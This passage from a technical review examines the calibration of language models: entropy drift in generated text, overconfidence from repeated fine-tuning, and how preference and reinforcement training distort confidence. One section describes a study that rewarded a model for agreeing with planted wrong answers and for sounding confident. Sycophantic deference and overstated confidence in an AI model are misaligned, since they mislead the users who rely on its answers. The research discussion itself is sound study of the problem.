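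| Model | Loss saved by recalibration | Equivalent gap (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M | 0.0004% | 0.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.017% | 1.4 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.044% | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.022% | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.011% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.001% | 0.3 |
| Delphi-447M | 0.014% | 1.5 |
| Delphi-9.7B | None | None |

Calibration improved with size in the Qwen2.5 and Delphi families but worsened among the larger Pythia models. The test texts came from an August 2026 web crawl, years after the Pile was compiled, so the age of Pythia's training data may partly explain the worsening. All the calibration gaps are small, but they are minimums because a two-number correction misses some errors.

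A more thorough correction is possible for models that predict one byte at a time, since they have only 256 options. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained a series of these models and fitted a small neural network that could revise the entire distribution. The correction lowered the loss by 0.0060 nats per byte for a model with 0.8 million parameters, but by only 0.0003 for one with 170 million. The models were trained on broadly similar amounts of text per parameter. When the smallest model was given eight times as much text, the correction still lowered its loss by 0.0050. This fits the theory of local optimality, because a larger network has more capacity to make such corrections itself.

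Model size affects calibration more clearly on multiple-choice questions. Zhu and colleagues found that ECE on MMLU fell with each increase in Pythia model size. LLaMA-2, FLAN-T5 and OPT showed the same pattern, though there were exceptions among the original LLaMA models.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration did not improve with scale when free answers were grouped by meaning. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't publish how much data and computation went into a model. Among base models that answered directly, accuracy and semantic calibration error were uncorrelated on all four question sets. Even the smallest of these models were well calibrated, so the larger ones had little room to improve.

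These findings are compatible. Multiple-choice tests require a model to match an answer's content to its letter, which small base models do badly. Short answers to trivia questions are closer to ordinary text. Multiple-choice calibration may therefore improve with size partly because larger models handle the format better, although neither study tested this explanation.

ECE can also improve solely because accuracy rises. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) examines the confidence that small models state in words. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and test. Larger models had a lower ECE because their accuracy rose toward this nearly fixed level. If a model always states 90% confidence, its ECE is 0.50 when it is right 40% of the time and 0.10 when it is right 80% of the time. On questions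 hard enough to lower its accuracy to the smaller model's level, the larger model would be just as overconfident.

### Entropy on a model's own text

All of these tests score a model on text or questions that people wrote. When a model writes a long passage, most of the context for each new token is its own earlier output. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang examine whether its probabilities remain sensible in that situation. A model p is entropy calibrated if

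average of −ln p(text) over text it generates = average of −ln p(text) over human text.

The left side is the model's entropy and the right side is its loss. If a model has a loss of 2.5 nats per token on human stories but an entropy of 3.0 nats per token when it writes stories, its entropy calibration error is 0.5 nats per token. Text with too much entropy tends to be incoherent, and text with too little tends to be repetitive.

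This differs from the equality between entropy and loss for a calibrated next-token predictor, where both averages are over human text. A model could satisfy that equality exactly and still fail this test, because the text it generates may lead it into contexts that never occur in human text.

Braverman and colleagues introduced entropy calibration in 2020. They found that a model's entropy begins close to its loss and then rises as the generated text gets longer. The cause is a mismatch between training and use. In training, every prediction follows real text. In generation, each token the model samples becomes part of the context. An odd word puts the model in an unfamiliar context, where its predictions are less certain, which makes another odd word more likely. If ε is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's, their theory allows the entropy at step t to differ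 from the loss by as much as

ε + √(εt).

The second term doubles each time the text length quadruples, so even a model with a small error at each step can drift a long way.

### Larger models drift almost as much

Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families, with between 410 million and 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a short story or a solution to a programming problem, and continued the text for up to 1,024 tokens. For stories and solutions, the model also received the writing prompt or the problem. They used 5,000 examples of each kind and subtracted the model's loss on the human versions from its entropy.

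The entropy was well above the loss and rose as the text grew longer, while the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. To measure the effect of model size, Cao and colleagues fitted a power law in which the error is proportional to Nᵇ, where N is the number of parameters. A value of b near zero means that model size hardly affects the error.

| Families | Exponent b for prose | Exponent b for code | Error removed by a tenfold larger model |
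| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 and Pythia | About 0 | About −0.2 | None on prose, 37% on code |
| Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | About −0.13 | About −0.35 | 26% on prose, 55% on code |

The newer families do better. Cao and colleagues speculate that this is because the families' developers finished pretraining on cleaner and less varied data, but most of the developers haven't published the details. Even at the newer families' rate, going from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters would only about halve the error on prose.

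Loss improves faster than calibration as models grow. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that a Pythia model ten times larger has about 36% less loss above the minimum possible for the text. They used web text rather than articles and stories, and the figure depends on that minimum, which is uncertain, but it is still far larger than the roughly zero improvement in calibration.

### The rare-token argument

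Cao and colleagues explain the slow improvement with a deliberately crude model of text generation. The model counts how often each token appears among m training tokens, then generates text by drawing tokens in proportion to those counts. If it draws a token that appeared only once in training, it produces high-entropy text from then on. The chance of this happening at each step is the number of tokens that appeared exactly once, divided by m. The average entropy per step rises at a rate proportional to this chance.

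How fast the chance falls with more data depends on how common rare tokens are. Suppose the i-th most frequent token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. A token typically appears once if its expected count, which is proportional to m/i^α, is around 1. This happens at ranks around m^(1/α), and the number of tokens in that region also grows as m^(1/α). Dividing by m gives

chance of derailing ∝ m^(1/α − 1).

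Ten times as much data cuts the chance of derailing by 54% when α = 1.5 (an exponent of −0.33), but by only 19% when α = 1.1 (an exponent of −0.09). As α approaches 1, the benefit disappears, because a larger corpus keeps adding new tokens that appear just once.

Cao and colleagues measured α for their three datasets:

| Text | α | Predicted exponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | 0.09 |
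| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 |

The formula requires α to be above 1, so the positive exponent for Wikipedia is best read as no improvement. The predicted exponents are close to the measured ones, which range from 0 to −0.13 for prose and from −0.2 to −0.35 for code. One rare word doesn't derail a real language model, but Cao and colleagues suggest that ideas and situations in text are distributed much as words are. However much text a model is trained on, some of them will have appeared only once.

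The agreement is suggestive, but three datasets are very few, and two of them have similar values of α. The argument is also about the amount of training data, whereas the experiment varied the size of the model. Cao and colleagues assume that the two grow together, but Pythia models of every size saw the same text. The crude model would therefore predict no improvement with size for Pythia on code, where the measured exponent was about −0.2. Larger models may recover better from an unusual token, which a table of counts can't do.

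### Lower entropy at the cost of higher loss

The usual remedy is to sample at a temperature below 1 or to exclude unlikely tokens. Cao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8, which lowered entropy but raised the loss on human text. Entropy and loss were equal at a similar temperature for small and large models, as we would expect if models of both sizes drift by similar amounts.

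The model's next-token probabilities were already close to calibrated on human text, so a lower temperature makes them overconfident there and raises the loss. Lowering the temperature compensates for errors that accumulate over hundreds of tokens, but it does so by distorting every prediction.

Cao and colleagues prove that a better correction exists in principle. It favors tokens that lead to more predictable text:

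new probability ∝ exp((1 + a) ln p − a × H),

where p is the token's original probability, H is the entropy of the rest of the text if the model chooses that token, and a is a weight fitted to minimize the loss. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, but one leads to 100 nats of future entropy and the other to 110. With a = 0.01, their probabilities become 0.525 and 0.475. If the estimates of H are accurate enough, this procedure brings entropy close to the loss without raising the loss. It is impractical, however, because it needs a separate predictor of future entropy for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

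### Why some kinds of calibration follow the loss

Pretraining directly penalizes miscalibrated next-token predictions, so next-token calibration improves at first as the loss falls. After the easy corrections, little calibration error remains, and further reductions in loss come from learning more about the text. Semantic calibration appears to behave similarly, since small base models are already well calibrated and the correction curves for Olmo and Marin are stable. Multiple-choice calibration can improve for longer, but part of that improvement may come from the model learning the test format or becoming less confident in its guesses.

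Entropy calibration lacks this direct connection because pretraining never computes the loss on text the model wrote. A better next-token predictor makes fewer errors that could accumulate, but so far this has improved entropy calibration very little on prose. Cao and colleagues compared finished models, so their results don't show how entropy calibration changes between checkpoints of a single run.

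## Why can calibration worsen while the loss keeps falling?

Pretraining on fresh text tends to leave a model's next-token probabilities well calibrated. In other settings, calibration can worsen while the loss falls, and the reason depends on whether held-out loss is falling along with training loss. If held-out loss is rising, the model is overfitting. It becomes more confident on examples it has already seen, and that confidence carries over to new questions that it gets wrong. If held-out loss is also falling, the model is predicting new data better overall, even though its probabilities are less well calibrated. The training curve can look the same in both cases, so they are easy to confuse.

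### Overfitting the log loss

A large network trained on the same examples often enough will usually get nearly all of them right, but its training loss can still fall. When the right answer has the highest logit on every training example, multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 lowers the loss on each example without changing any answers. The softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1, so scaling up the logits can always lower the loss a little further. Guo and colleagues use this to explain why larger networks tend to be more overconfident. On new data, the larger logits also raise the model's confidence in its mistakes.

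*Forking* (2026), a study of language models that train repeatedly on the same text, has an example small enough to work through. In the training text, "petting your" was followed by "dog" once and by "cat" never. In a larger sample of held-out text, it was followed by "dog" ten times and "cat" four times. If we ignore all other words, the losses in nats for different predictions are:

| Probability of "dog" | Training loss | Held-out loss | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
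| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.32 | 0.28 |

The top prediction is "dog" in every row, so accuracy on the held-out text stays at 71%. Training loss falls from each row to the next, but held-out loss starts to rise once the probability of "dog" passes its true frequency. The model can't learn from a single training example that the probability should stop at 71%. What it has learned about cats elsewhere in the text might keep the probability near that level, but each further pass over the example pushes it closer to 1.

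Guo and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2017 when they trained a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), they cut the learning rate to a tenth, and test error and held-out loss dropped immediately. Held-out loss then rose during the rest of training while test error fell from 29% to 27%, because the network's probabilities became less accurate even as it classified more images correctly.

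They also varied weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Calibration kept improving as they increased the penalty, well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. This fits the explanation, since smaller weights tend to produce smaller logits.

A developer who picks the checkpoint with the best accuracy may pick an overconfident one. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026) fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to detect stigma about stuttering in Turkish text, and chose checkpoints by their average classification score. That score was highest at epoch 15, but held-out loss was lowest at epoch 4.

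A small share of predictions can cause most of the rise in held-out loss. In a fine-tuning run described in *When Mean CE Fails* (2026), the average held-out loss rose by 60% between epochs 4 and 12, from 0.216 to 0.346, while accuracy stayed within about four percentage points of its peak. The median loss was close to zero and still falling, but the 95th percentile rose by 47% and the 99th by 77%.

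In this run, the loss rose by a similar proportion on questions the model answered correctly, so confident mistakes don't fully explain the increase. A model can give a correct answer while assigning very little probability to the exact wording of the reference answer, which may also have raised the loss.

### Repeated and fresh data

This kind of overfitting requires the model to train on the same examples more than once. Carrell and colleagues tested how much repetition matters by training image classifiers to tell cars from trucks. Some models trained on the same 10,000 images 100 times, and others trained on a million different images once, so the total was the same.

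With repeated images, one model went through three stages:

- **By batch 608:** test error was still high, but the model was well calibrated on both training and test images.
- **By batch 992:** test error had fallen further, but ECE on test images was rising. Most predictions had a confidence of 0.9 or more.
- **By batch 4,032:** error and ECE on the training images were approaching zero, while ECE on the test images had risen almost to the test error.

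The last stage is what we'd expect from a model that has memorized its training set. If it gives each of its answers 100% confidence but gets 15% of new images wrong, its ECE on those images is 0.15.

ECE on the training images was close to zero from early in training, even while the model was still misclassifying many of them. ECE measured on training data therefore doesn't show whether the model is overconfident on new data. The difference between training and test error is more useful, because the difference in ECE didn't exceed it in these experiments. If training error is 2% and test error is 10%, the ECE on new images would be at most about 0.08. Carrell and colleagues present this as an empirical pattern with exceptions.

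When each batch contained fresh images, ECE on test data stayed at or below about 0.05 throughout training, even early on when the model was often wrong. Each batch is effectively a test on new data, so overconfidence raises the training loss immediately. This is the main reason to expect better calibration from single-pass pretraining than from fine-tuning that repeats a small dataset. Carrell and colleagues studied only image classifiers, but held-out losses for language models follow a similar pattern.

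*When the Next Step Is Not One Step* (2026) fine-tuned a language model to predict how programs in the Go language would run. Training loss fell from 0.60 to 0.01 over three epochs. Held-out loss rose from 0.468 after the first epoch to 0.527 after the second and 0.566 after the third, so one epoch was enough.

Pretraining data can be repeated a few times without overfitting. In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), held-out loss fell steadily when models made 4 passes through their data. With 128 passes, it eventually rose for models trained mostly on next-token prediction. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that learn by filling in hidden tokens instead of predicting text in order. Larger models overfitted sooner and more unique text delayed overfitting, but with enough passes, held-out loss rose at every size.

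These losses don't directly show whether the models became overconfident. *Forking* offers better evidence because it compares predictive entropy with held-out loss, which are equal on average for a perfectly calibrated model. Near the end of the third pass through the data, an ordinary model had an entropy of 3.59 nats and a loss of 3.58. A second model, trained in the same setting but with added tables for n-grams (short sequences of tokens), had an entropy of 2.93 nats and a loss of 5.26, so it was much too confident. Repetition alone can't explain the difference, since both models had seen the data the same number of times. The tables presumably made it easier to memorize which token followed each sequence.

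A rise in loss on ordinary text doesn't necessarily mean worse calibration on multiple-choice questions. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) trained a next-token model with 1 billion parameters on 1.5 billion tokens, repeated 64 times. Held-out loss eventually rose, but benchmark accuracy kept improving.

Multiple-choice accuracy depends on the difference between the losses on the possible answers. Suppose the loss on the right answer rises from 3.0 to 4.0 nats while the loss on the only wrong answer rises from 3.5 to 5.5. Both answers have become less likely, but the model's normalized confidence in the right one has risen from 62% to 82%. If accuracy on such questions rose by the same amount, the model would still be calibrated.

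### Overconfidence in fine-tuned language models

In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) tracked confidence while fine-tuning two older models, RoBERTa and T5, on tasks such as classifying movie reviews as positive or negative. At first, accuracy and confidence rose at different speeds, and ECE fluctuated. Later, accuracy leveled off while confidence kept rising, and ECE rose too. Confidence in wrong predictions rose throughout.

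Chen and colleagues conclude that these models don't learn to become calibrated during training, but rising confidence in wrong predictions is weak evidence for that conclusion. Suppose a model is equally confident in every answer, and its confidence and accuracy rise together from 60% to 90%. Its confidence in its wrong answers rises by 30 points, even though it is perfectly calibrated throughout.

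Average confidence in wrong predictions and ECE can move in opposite directions. For one of their own remedies, they trained a second model to predict whether the first one was right and used its output as the confidence. On Amazon reviews, this cut the average confidence in wrong predictions from 82% to 3% but raised ECE from 4.9% to 20.7%. The rise in ECE late in fine-tuning is better evidence that calibration worsened than a rise in confidence in wrong predictions would be.

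Chen and colleagues measured accuracy, confidence and ECE, but not held-out loss. The held-out loss probably rose late in fine-tuning, when accuracy was flat and confidence was already too high. As in the biased coin example, moving a stated probability further above the true rate raises the expected loss. The loss could have fallen only if the models were also getting much better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

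How overconfident a model becomes during fine-tuning also depends on whether it could already answer the training questions. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) sorted science questions by whether Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, could already answer them. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of the two groups, keeping the total number of questions the same.

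When the model was trained on only known questions, accuracy leveled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, eventually averaging more than 85% even on wrong answers. When it was trained on only unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. This fits the mechanism described earlier, in which further training on a question the model already gets right mostly raises confidence. Leaving out known questions wasn't a dependable remedy, though, because removing a quarter of them improved calibration on one dataset and worsened it on another.

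Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* that calibration was best very early in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on SciQ, a set of four-option science questions. Between an early and a late checkpoint, accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4%, while ECE rose from 2.82% to 6.33%. SciQ's validation and test sets have 1,000 questions each, so the accuracy gain is four questions and could easily be due to chance, but the rise in ECE is much too large to be explained that way.

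Xie and colleagues don't report held-out loss either, but their figures strongly suggest that it rose. If the ECE came from overconfidence, average confidence at the late checkpoint was about 99.73%, while accuracy was 93.4%. If each answer is counted only as right or wrong, these values imply a calibration error of about 0.15 nats per question, up from about 0.01 nats at the early checkpoint.

The loss could still have fallen only if refinement error fell by more than 0.14 nats. With an initial accuracy of 93%, refinement error started at 0.25 nats at most, so the model would have had to remove more than half of it while getting only four more questions right, which is hard to believe.

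The result for Qwen3-8B-Base is less clear. Its accuracy rose from 95.3% to 96.7%, and its ECE rose from 2.37% to 3.14%. The gain in accuracy is larger and the increase in ECE much smaller, so held-out loss could have risen or fallen.

After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama3-8B was close to the worst ECE that an overconfident model can have at its level of accuracy. These are averages over three runs:

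| Test | Error rate | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 18.7% | 17.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 7.2% | 6.5% |
| SciQ | 6.6% | 6.4% |

A model certain of every answer would have an ECE equal to its error rate, and the memorizing image classifier came close to this. ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy are sets of school science questions. Llama3-8B was almost as confident on the questions it got wrong as on those it got right.

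The model was about as accurate without this confidence. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned it again with penalties for moving too far from the predictions and internal features of an early checkpoint, taken either from before fine-tuning or from its first 5 to 15 steps. On ARC-Challenge, the penalties cut ECE from 17.2% to 3.6%, while accuracy fell only from 81.3% to 80.9%. With a later, more overconfident checkpoint as the reference, ECE was 9.7%.

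### When held-out loss falls too

Held-out loss falls whenever refinement error falls by more than calibration error rises, as happened between checkpoints A and B in the earlier example. There is much less evidence of this in language models than of ordinary overfitting. The clearest example comes from a recalibration experiment on an image classifier. In *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026) froze the classifier and trained a small network to choose a temperature for each image, using log loss as the only training objective.

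Log loss fell throughout the 80 epochs of training, but ECE began to rise after epoch 30. By epoch 80, log loss had fallen another 15% and ECE had risen by 8% in relative terms, so an ECE of 2.0% would have become about 2.2%. Accuracy stayed the same, as it always does under temperature scaling. Choosing a separate temperature for each image can still improve discrimination by giving the classifier's likely mistakes lower confidence than its likely successes.

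Loss and ECE can also diverge without any change in discrimination. Suppose a model answers two kinds of yes-or-no questions, and we lower the temperature from 1 to 0.87 for both:

| Share of questions | True rate | Stated before | Stated after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 90% | 60% | 61.5% |
| 70% | 80% | 80% | 83.1% |

The average loss falls from 0.516 to 0.513 nats, while ECE rises from 0.090 to 0.107. The model distinguishes the two kinds of question exactly as well as before, so refinement error hasn't changed, and the whole fall in loss comes from lower calibration error as measured by log loss. ECE rises anyway because log loss, unlike ECE, penalizes large gaps between confidence and accuracy disproportionately.

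Guo, Tao and colleagues prove that when one temperature adjustment covers both underconfident and overconfident predictions, it can lower log loss while worsening a smooth measure of calibration. Their experiment doesn't show how much of the rise in ECE came from this effect. It used a small recalibration network attached to an image classifier, so it shows that calibration can worsen on held-out data while log loss falls, but not how often this happens when a language model is training.

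If held-out loss is still falling, it makes more sense to keep training and recalibrate later than to stop early to protect calibration and lose further improvement. Stopping early is more attractive when held-out loss is rising, but it isn't always best. Guo and colleagues' image classifier became more accurate while its held-out loss rose, and recalibrating the final model would have kept the gain in accuracy.

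### Reading the three curves together

The table lists common combinations of training loss, held-out loss and held-out ECE, with a likely cause for each. A developer would need further checks to confirm the cause.

| Training loss | Held-out loss | Held-out ECE | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls | Falls | Falls or stays low | The model is learning from fresh or lightly repeated data |
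| Falls | Rises | Rises | Overfitting: confidence keeps growing after accuracy on new data has leveled off |
| Falls | Falls | Rises | Discrimination is improving faster than calibration is worsening, or a few large gaps are shrinking while many small ones grow |
| Falls | Roughly flat | Rises | Better discrimination and growing overconfidence are canceling out, often shortly before held-out loss starts to rise |
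| Falls | Rises | Roughly flat | The model is getting worse at predicting the held-out data but lowering its confidence to match, or a few very unlikely tokens are raising the average loss |

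## What does post-training do to the link between loss and calibration?

The table applies to training that lowers log loss on a body of text. Much of post-training optimizes something else, such as a reward for correct answers or for responses that people prefer, and a model can usually score better on these by becoming more confident than its accuracy justifies. The loss reported during such training may not measure the model's probabilities at all.

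### One belief under two objectives

Suppose a model must choose between answers A and B, and given everything it has learned, A is correct with probability 0.6. If the model says A with probability q, its expected log loss is lowest when q equals the true probability, 0.6, as in the biased coin example.

Now replace the loss with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is

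0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.

This is a straight line, so the best q is 1. The model then always says A and is right 60% of the time.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, equal to a weight β times the KL divergence from it. If the model starts at q = 0.6, training now maximizes

0.4 + 0.2q − β × [q ln(q/0.6) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.4)].

Setting the slope to zero gives

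ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.2/β.

With β = 0.1, the odds of saying A rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e² = 11.1, so the best q is about 0.92. Expected reward rises from 0.52 to 0.58, but expected log loss also rises, from 0.67 to 1.05 nats.

For any other starting probability p, the 0.2 in the last formula becomes 2p − 1. With the same β of 0.1:

| Chance that A is right | Probability of saying A after training | Temperature that would undo the change |
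| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 0.77 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 5.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 5.7 |
| 0.9 | Above 0.9999 | 4.6 |

The temperatures are similar, so temperature scaling could correct most of the miscalibration. Without the penalty, q would be 1 in every row, and nobody could recover the original probabilities from it. In the earlier decomposition, the penalized reward adds only calibration error, while the unpenalized reward also raises refinement error because it destroys information.

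Preference training has a similar effect. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, without a separate reward model, using a log loss that scores predictions of which response people preferred. When this loss is at its minimum, the model's odds between two responses equal their starting odds times the human preference odds raised to the power 1/β. If two responses start out equally likely and 60% of people prefer one of them, a β of 0.1 gives odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model produces the preferred response about 98% of the time when it gives one of the two.

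Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call this preference collapse in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one answer letter whether or not that letter is correct.

Benchmarks can add to the pressure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers only as right or wrong, so a developer who picks checkpoints by their scores has no reason to prefer a model that expresses doubt.

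### A loss whose value means little

In reinforcement learning, the number on the loss curve is usually a surrogate, a quantity that engineers choose because its gradient points toward higher reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to each question, and a grader scores them.
2. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
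3. Training maximizes the average of each token's advantage times the ratio of its new probability to its old one, with limits on how much the ratio can count.

At the first update on a batch, the model hasn't changed yet, so every ratio is 1 and the surrogate equals the average advantage, which is zero by construction. If six of eight answers are right, the right ones have an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73. If only two are right, the figures are 1.73 and −0.58. Both groups average to zero, so the surrogate is the same for a model that is right 75% of the time as for one that is right 25% of the time, and it doesn't show whether either is well calibrated.

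The logged loss can even rise while training works as intended if it includes a KL penalty. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) used GRPO with a penalty weight of 0.1, and the loss grew from 0.00007 to 0.016 over 750 steps. If the penalty accounts for nearly all of that increase, the curve mostly shows the KL divergence from the starting model rising to about 0.16 nats.

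### Before and after preference training

The best-known evidence is a pair of histograms that OpenAI published in 2023 and Kalai and colleagues reprint. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but poorly calibrated after reinforcement learning. The histograms cover one old model at two points in its training, so they don't show when calibration worsened or how typical the change was.

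Nakkiran and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of a single stage. They compared the base model Mistral-7B with a version after supervised fine-tuning on instructions and a version that had also gone through DPO. When the models answered in full sentences, the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. We'd expect this result if the change of objective causes the miscalibration.

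Post-training can also leave a model underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many post-trained models were overconfident, but those that reasoned step by step were underconfident on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems of OpenMathInstruct-2.

Zhu and colleagues found a different pattern when they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B for three epochs on one of two instruction datasets: Alpaca, which an OpenAI model generated from 175 seed tasks, or OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. Calibration generally worsened with each epoch. Training on Alpaca harmed it more, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the dataset's many similar examples. Training only a small LoRA adapter harmed calibration much less than training all the weights. On MMLU, though, the first epoch on OpenAssistant improved calibration, perhaps because the model was learning to follow the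 format.

They then trained the Alpaca model with reinforcement learning for another three epochs, using a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings of responses. ECE did not get significantly worse.

Several differences could explain why reinforcement learning looks harmless here and DPO looks harmful in the Mistral comparison:

- **Starting point:** Zhu and colleagues started from a model that instruction tuning had already made less calibrated, whereas the supervised version of Mistral was still fairly well calibrated and had more to lose.
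- **Size of the update:** they trained only a LoRA adapter, which may have kept the model close to where it started. In the two-answer example, a model that has moved only from 0.60 to 0.62 is still nearly calibrated.
- **What they measured:** they scored single tokens, including the next token of ordinary text, while Nakkiran and colleagues grouped whole answers by meaning.

Neither study varied these factors one at a time. I give the GPT-4 and Mistral results more weight as evidence of what preference training can do, because a small adapter run on an already miscalibrated model is a weak test.

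### When supervised or sycophantic training shifts confidence

Supervised fine-tuning can hurt calibration despite using a proper loss, partly because of the overfitting described earlier. The loss also promises calibration only on data like the curated responses, and evaluators usually test on something else. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on instructions and tested them on GlobalMMLU, a multiple-choice test in 42 languages. These are their averages for one of the instruction datasets, OpenHermes:

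| Model | Accuracy before → after | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, with label smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma2-2B | 32.6% → 37.2% | 5.1% | 31.7% | 4.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.4% → 37.2% | 4.1% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1% → 43.9% | 2.3% | 7.1% | 3.2% |

Confidence rose even in languages absent from the fine-tuning data, such as Yoruba, where accuracy didn't change. But on MMLU-ProX, a harder test, Mistral-7B's calibration improved, with its ECE falling from 15.0% to 13.2% as its accuracy rose from 23.8% to 27.5%.

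Label smoothing trains the model toward a target of about 0.9 for the correct token instead of 1, with the remaining 0.1 spread evenly over the vocabulary. This makes the loss improper. If a token's true probability is 0.6, the prediction that minimizes the loss is about 0.54. Label smoothing improved calibration here because it lowered the model's confidence, which offset the overconfidence from fine-tuning, so the right amount of smoothing depends on how overconfident the model would otherwise be.

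Sahoo tested a reward that should be much worse for calibration. It gave Qwen3-8B a point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, took one away for contradicting it, and added up to half a point for confident language. On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE was 9.7% before this training and 10.3% after, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). The experiment therefore did not show the "calibration collapse" in the paper's title.

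However, that is weak evidence that sycophantic training is safe. With 1,000 questions and 11 bins, sampling noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of a few percentage points, so the test could easily miss a small effect. The test questions also seem to have contained no planted answers, and a model could learn to defer to users without changing its probabilities on questions where the user gives no opinion.

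### Restoring calibration with log loss

Xiao and colleagues tried to improve the calibration of four models that they describe as trained on human preferences. They chose these models for their poor calibration, and note that the official Llama-3.1-8B was decently calibrated in their tests. Their initial measurements therefore don't show how common poor calibration is.

Their main method, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical questions) and OpenBookQA (science questions). The loss is the negative log probability of the correct letter. Adding an explicit penalty for calibration error made little difference, so they left it out of the main results. Those results therefore come from ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a proper loss, on the same kind of question as the test.

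A second method also trains the model to predict the text of the questions. This raises accuracy but harms calibration, so it includes the explicit penalty. At each round, the method sorts the training questions into bins by confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin, and penalizes the squared distance between the model's probabilities and targets based on that accuracy. The results on 2,000 test questions from the same three datasets were:

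| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, main method | ECE, second method | Accuracy before / main / second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% | 9.0% | 62% / 64% / 83% |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 4.7% | 43% / 45% / 60% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 9.9% | 62% / 66% / 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 9.8% | 63% / 65% / 83% |

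The main method cut ECE from 14–20% to 2–7% and slightly improved accuracy. The models' scores on tests of human preference stayed about the same, so the method reduced overconfidence without undoing the preference training.

Temperature scaling is more competitive than the table suggests. On class-wise ECE, it beat the main method for all four models. On ARC-Challenge, whose questions were not in the training data, it did better than the main method for Vicuna and about equally well for Llama, but much worse for Olmo and Mistral. Jin and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the first, argue that a temperature fitted on one subject area doesn't carry over to others. To address this weakness, they propose adjusting the model during training instead, with an objective that raises its predictive entropy on held-out questions.

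Xiao and colleagues explain the gap between their two methods with a theory of how well calibrated a model can be at a given accuracy. In this theory, a* is the accuracy of the most accurate model with an ECE of zero.

- In the **calibratable regime**, a model's accuracy a is at most a*. It can reach an ECE of zero without losing accuracy, and the theory puts its ECE between 0 and 2(a* − a).
- In the **non-calibratable regime**, its accuracy is above a*. Its ECE must be above zero, and the upper limit is 2(a − a*).

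If a* is 60%, a model with 50% accuracy has an ECE between 0 and 0.20, while a model with 70% accuracy can't be perfectly calibrated. The ECE of poorly trained models can exceed the upper limits, but Xiao and colleagues expect fine-tuning to bring it back within range. They place the preference-trained models in the calibratable regime and think the second method moves them out of it.

The non-calibratable regime exists only if the network can't make a crude correction to its probabilities. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time whichever letter it picks. If it always gave its chosen letter 70% and split the other 30% among the remaining letters according to how often each was right, it would be perfectly calibrated at the same accuracy, so a* would be at least 70%. The trade-off is therefore better read as a finding about particular models and training methods than as a fundamental limit.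 Xiao and colleagues leave open where the threshold lies for a given architecture.

The experiments show a real trade-off between accuracy and calibration. Training with only the second method's text and answer losses gave 90% accuracy but poor calibration. Training with only the calibration penalty brought ECE close to zero, but the model was guessing, with 25% accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, the second method was no more accurate than the main one. The accuracy gains are surprisingly large for 3,000 training questions, and overlap between the training and test questions is one possible explanation worth ruling out.

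### Rewards for checkable answers

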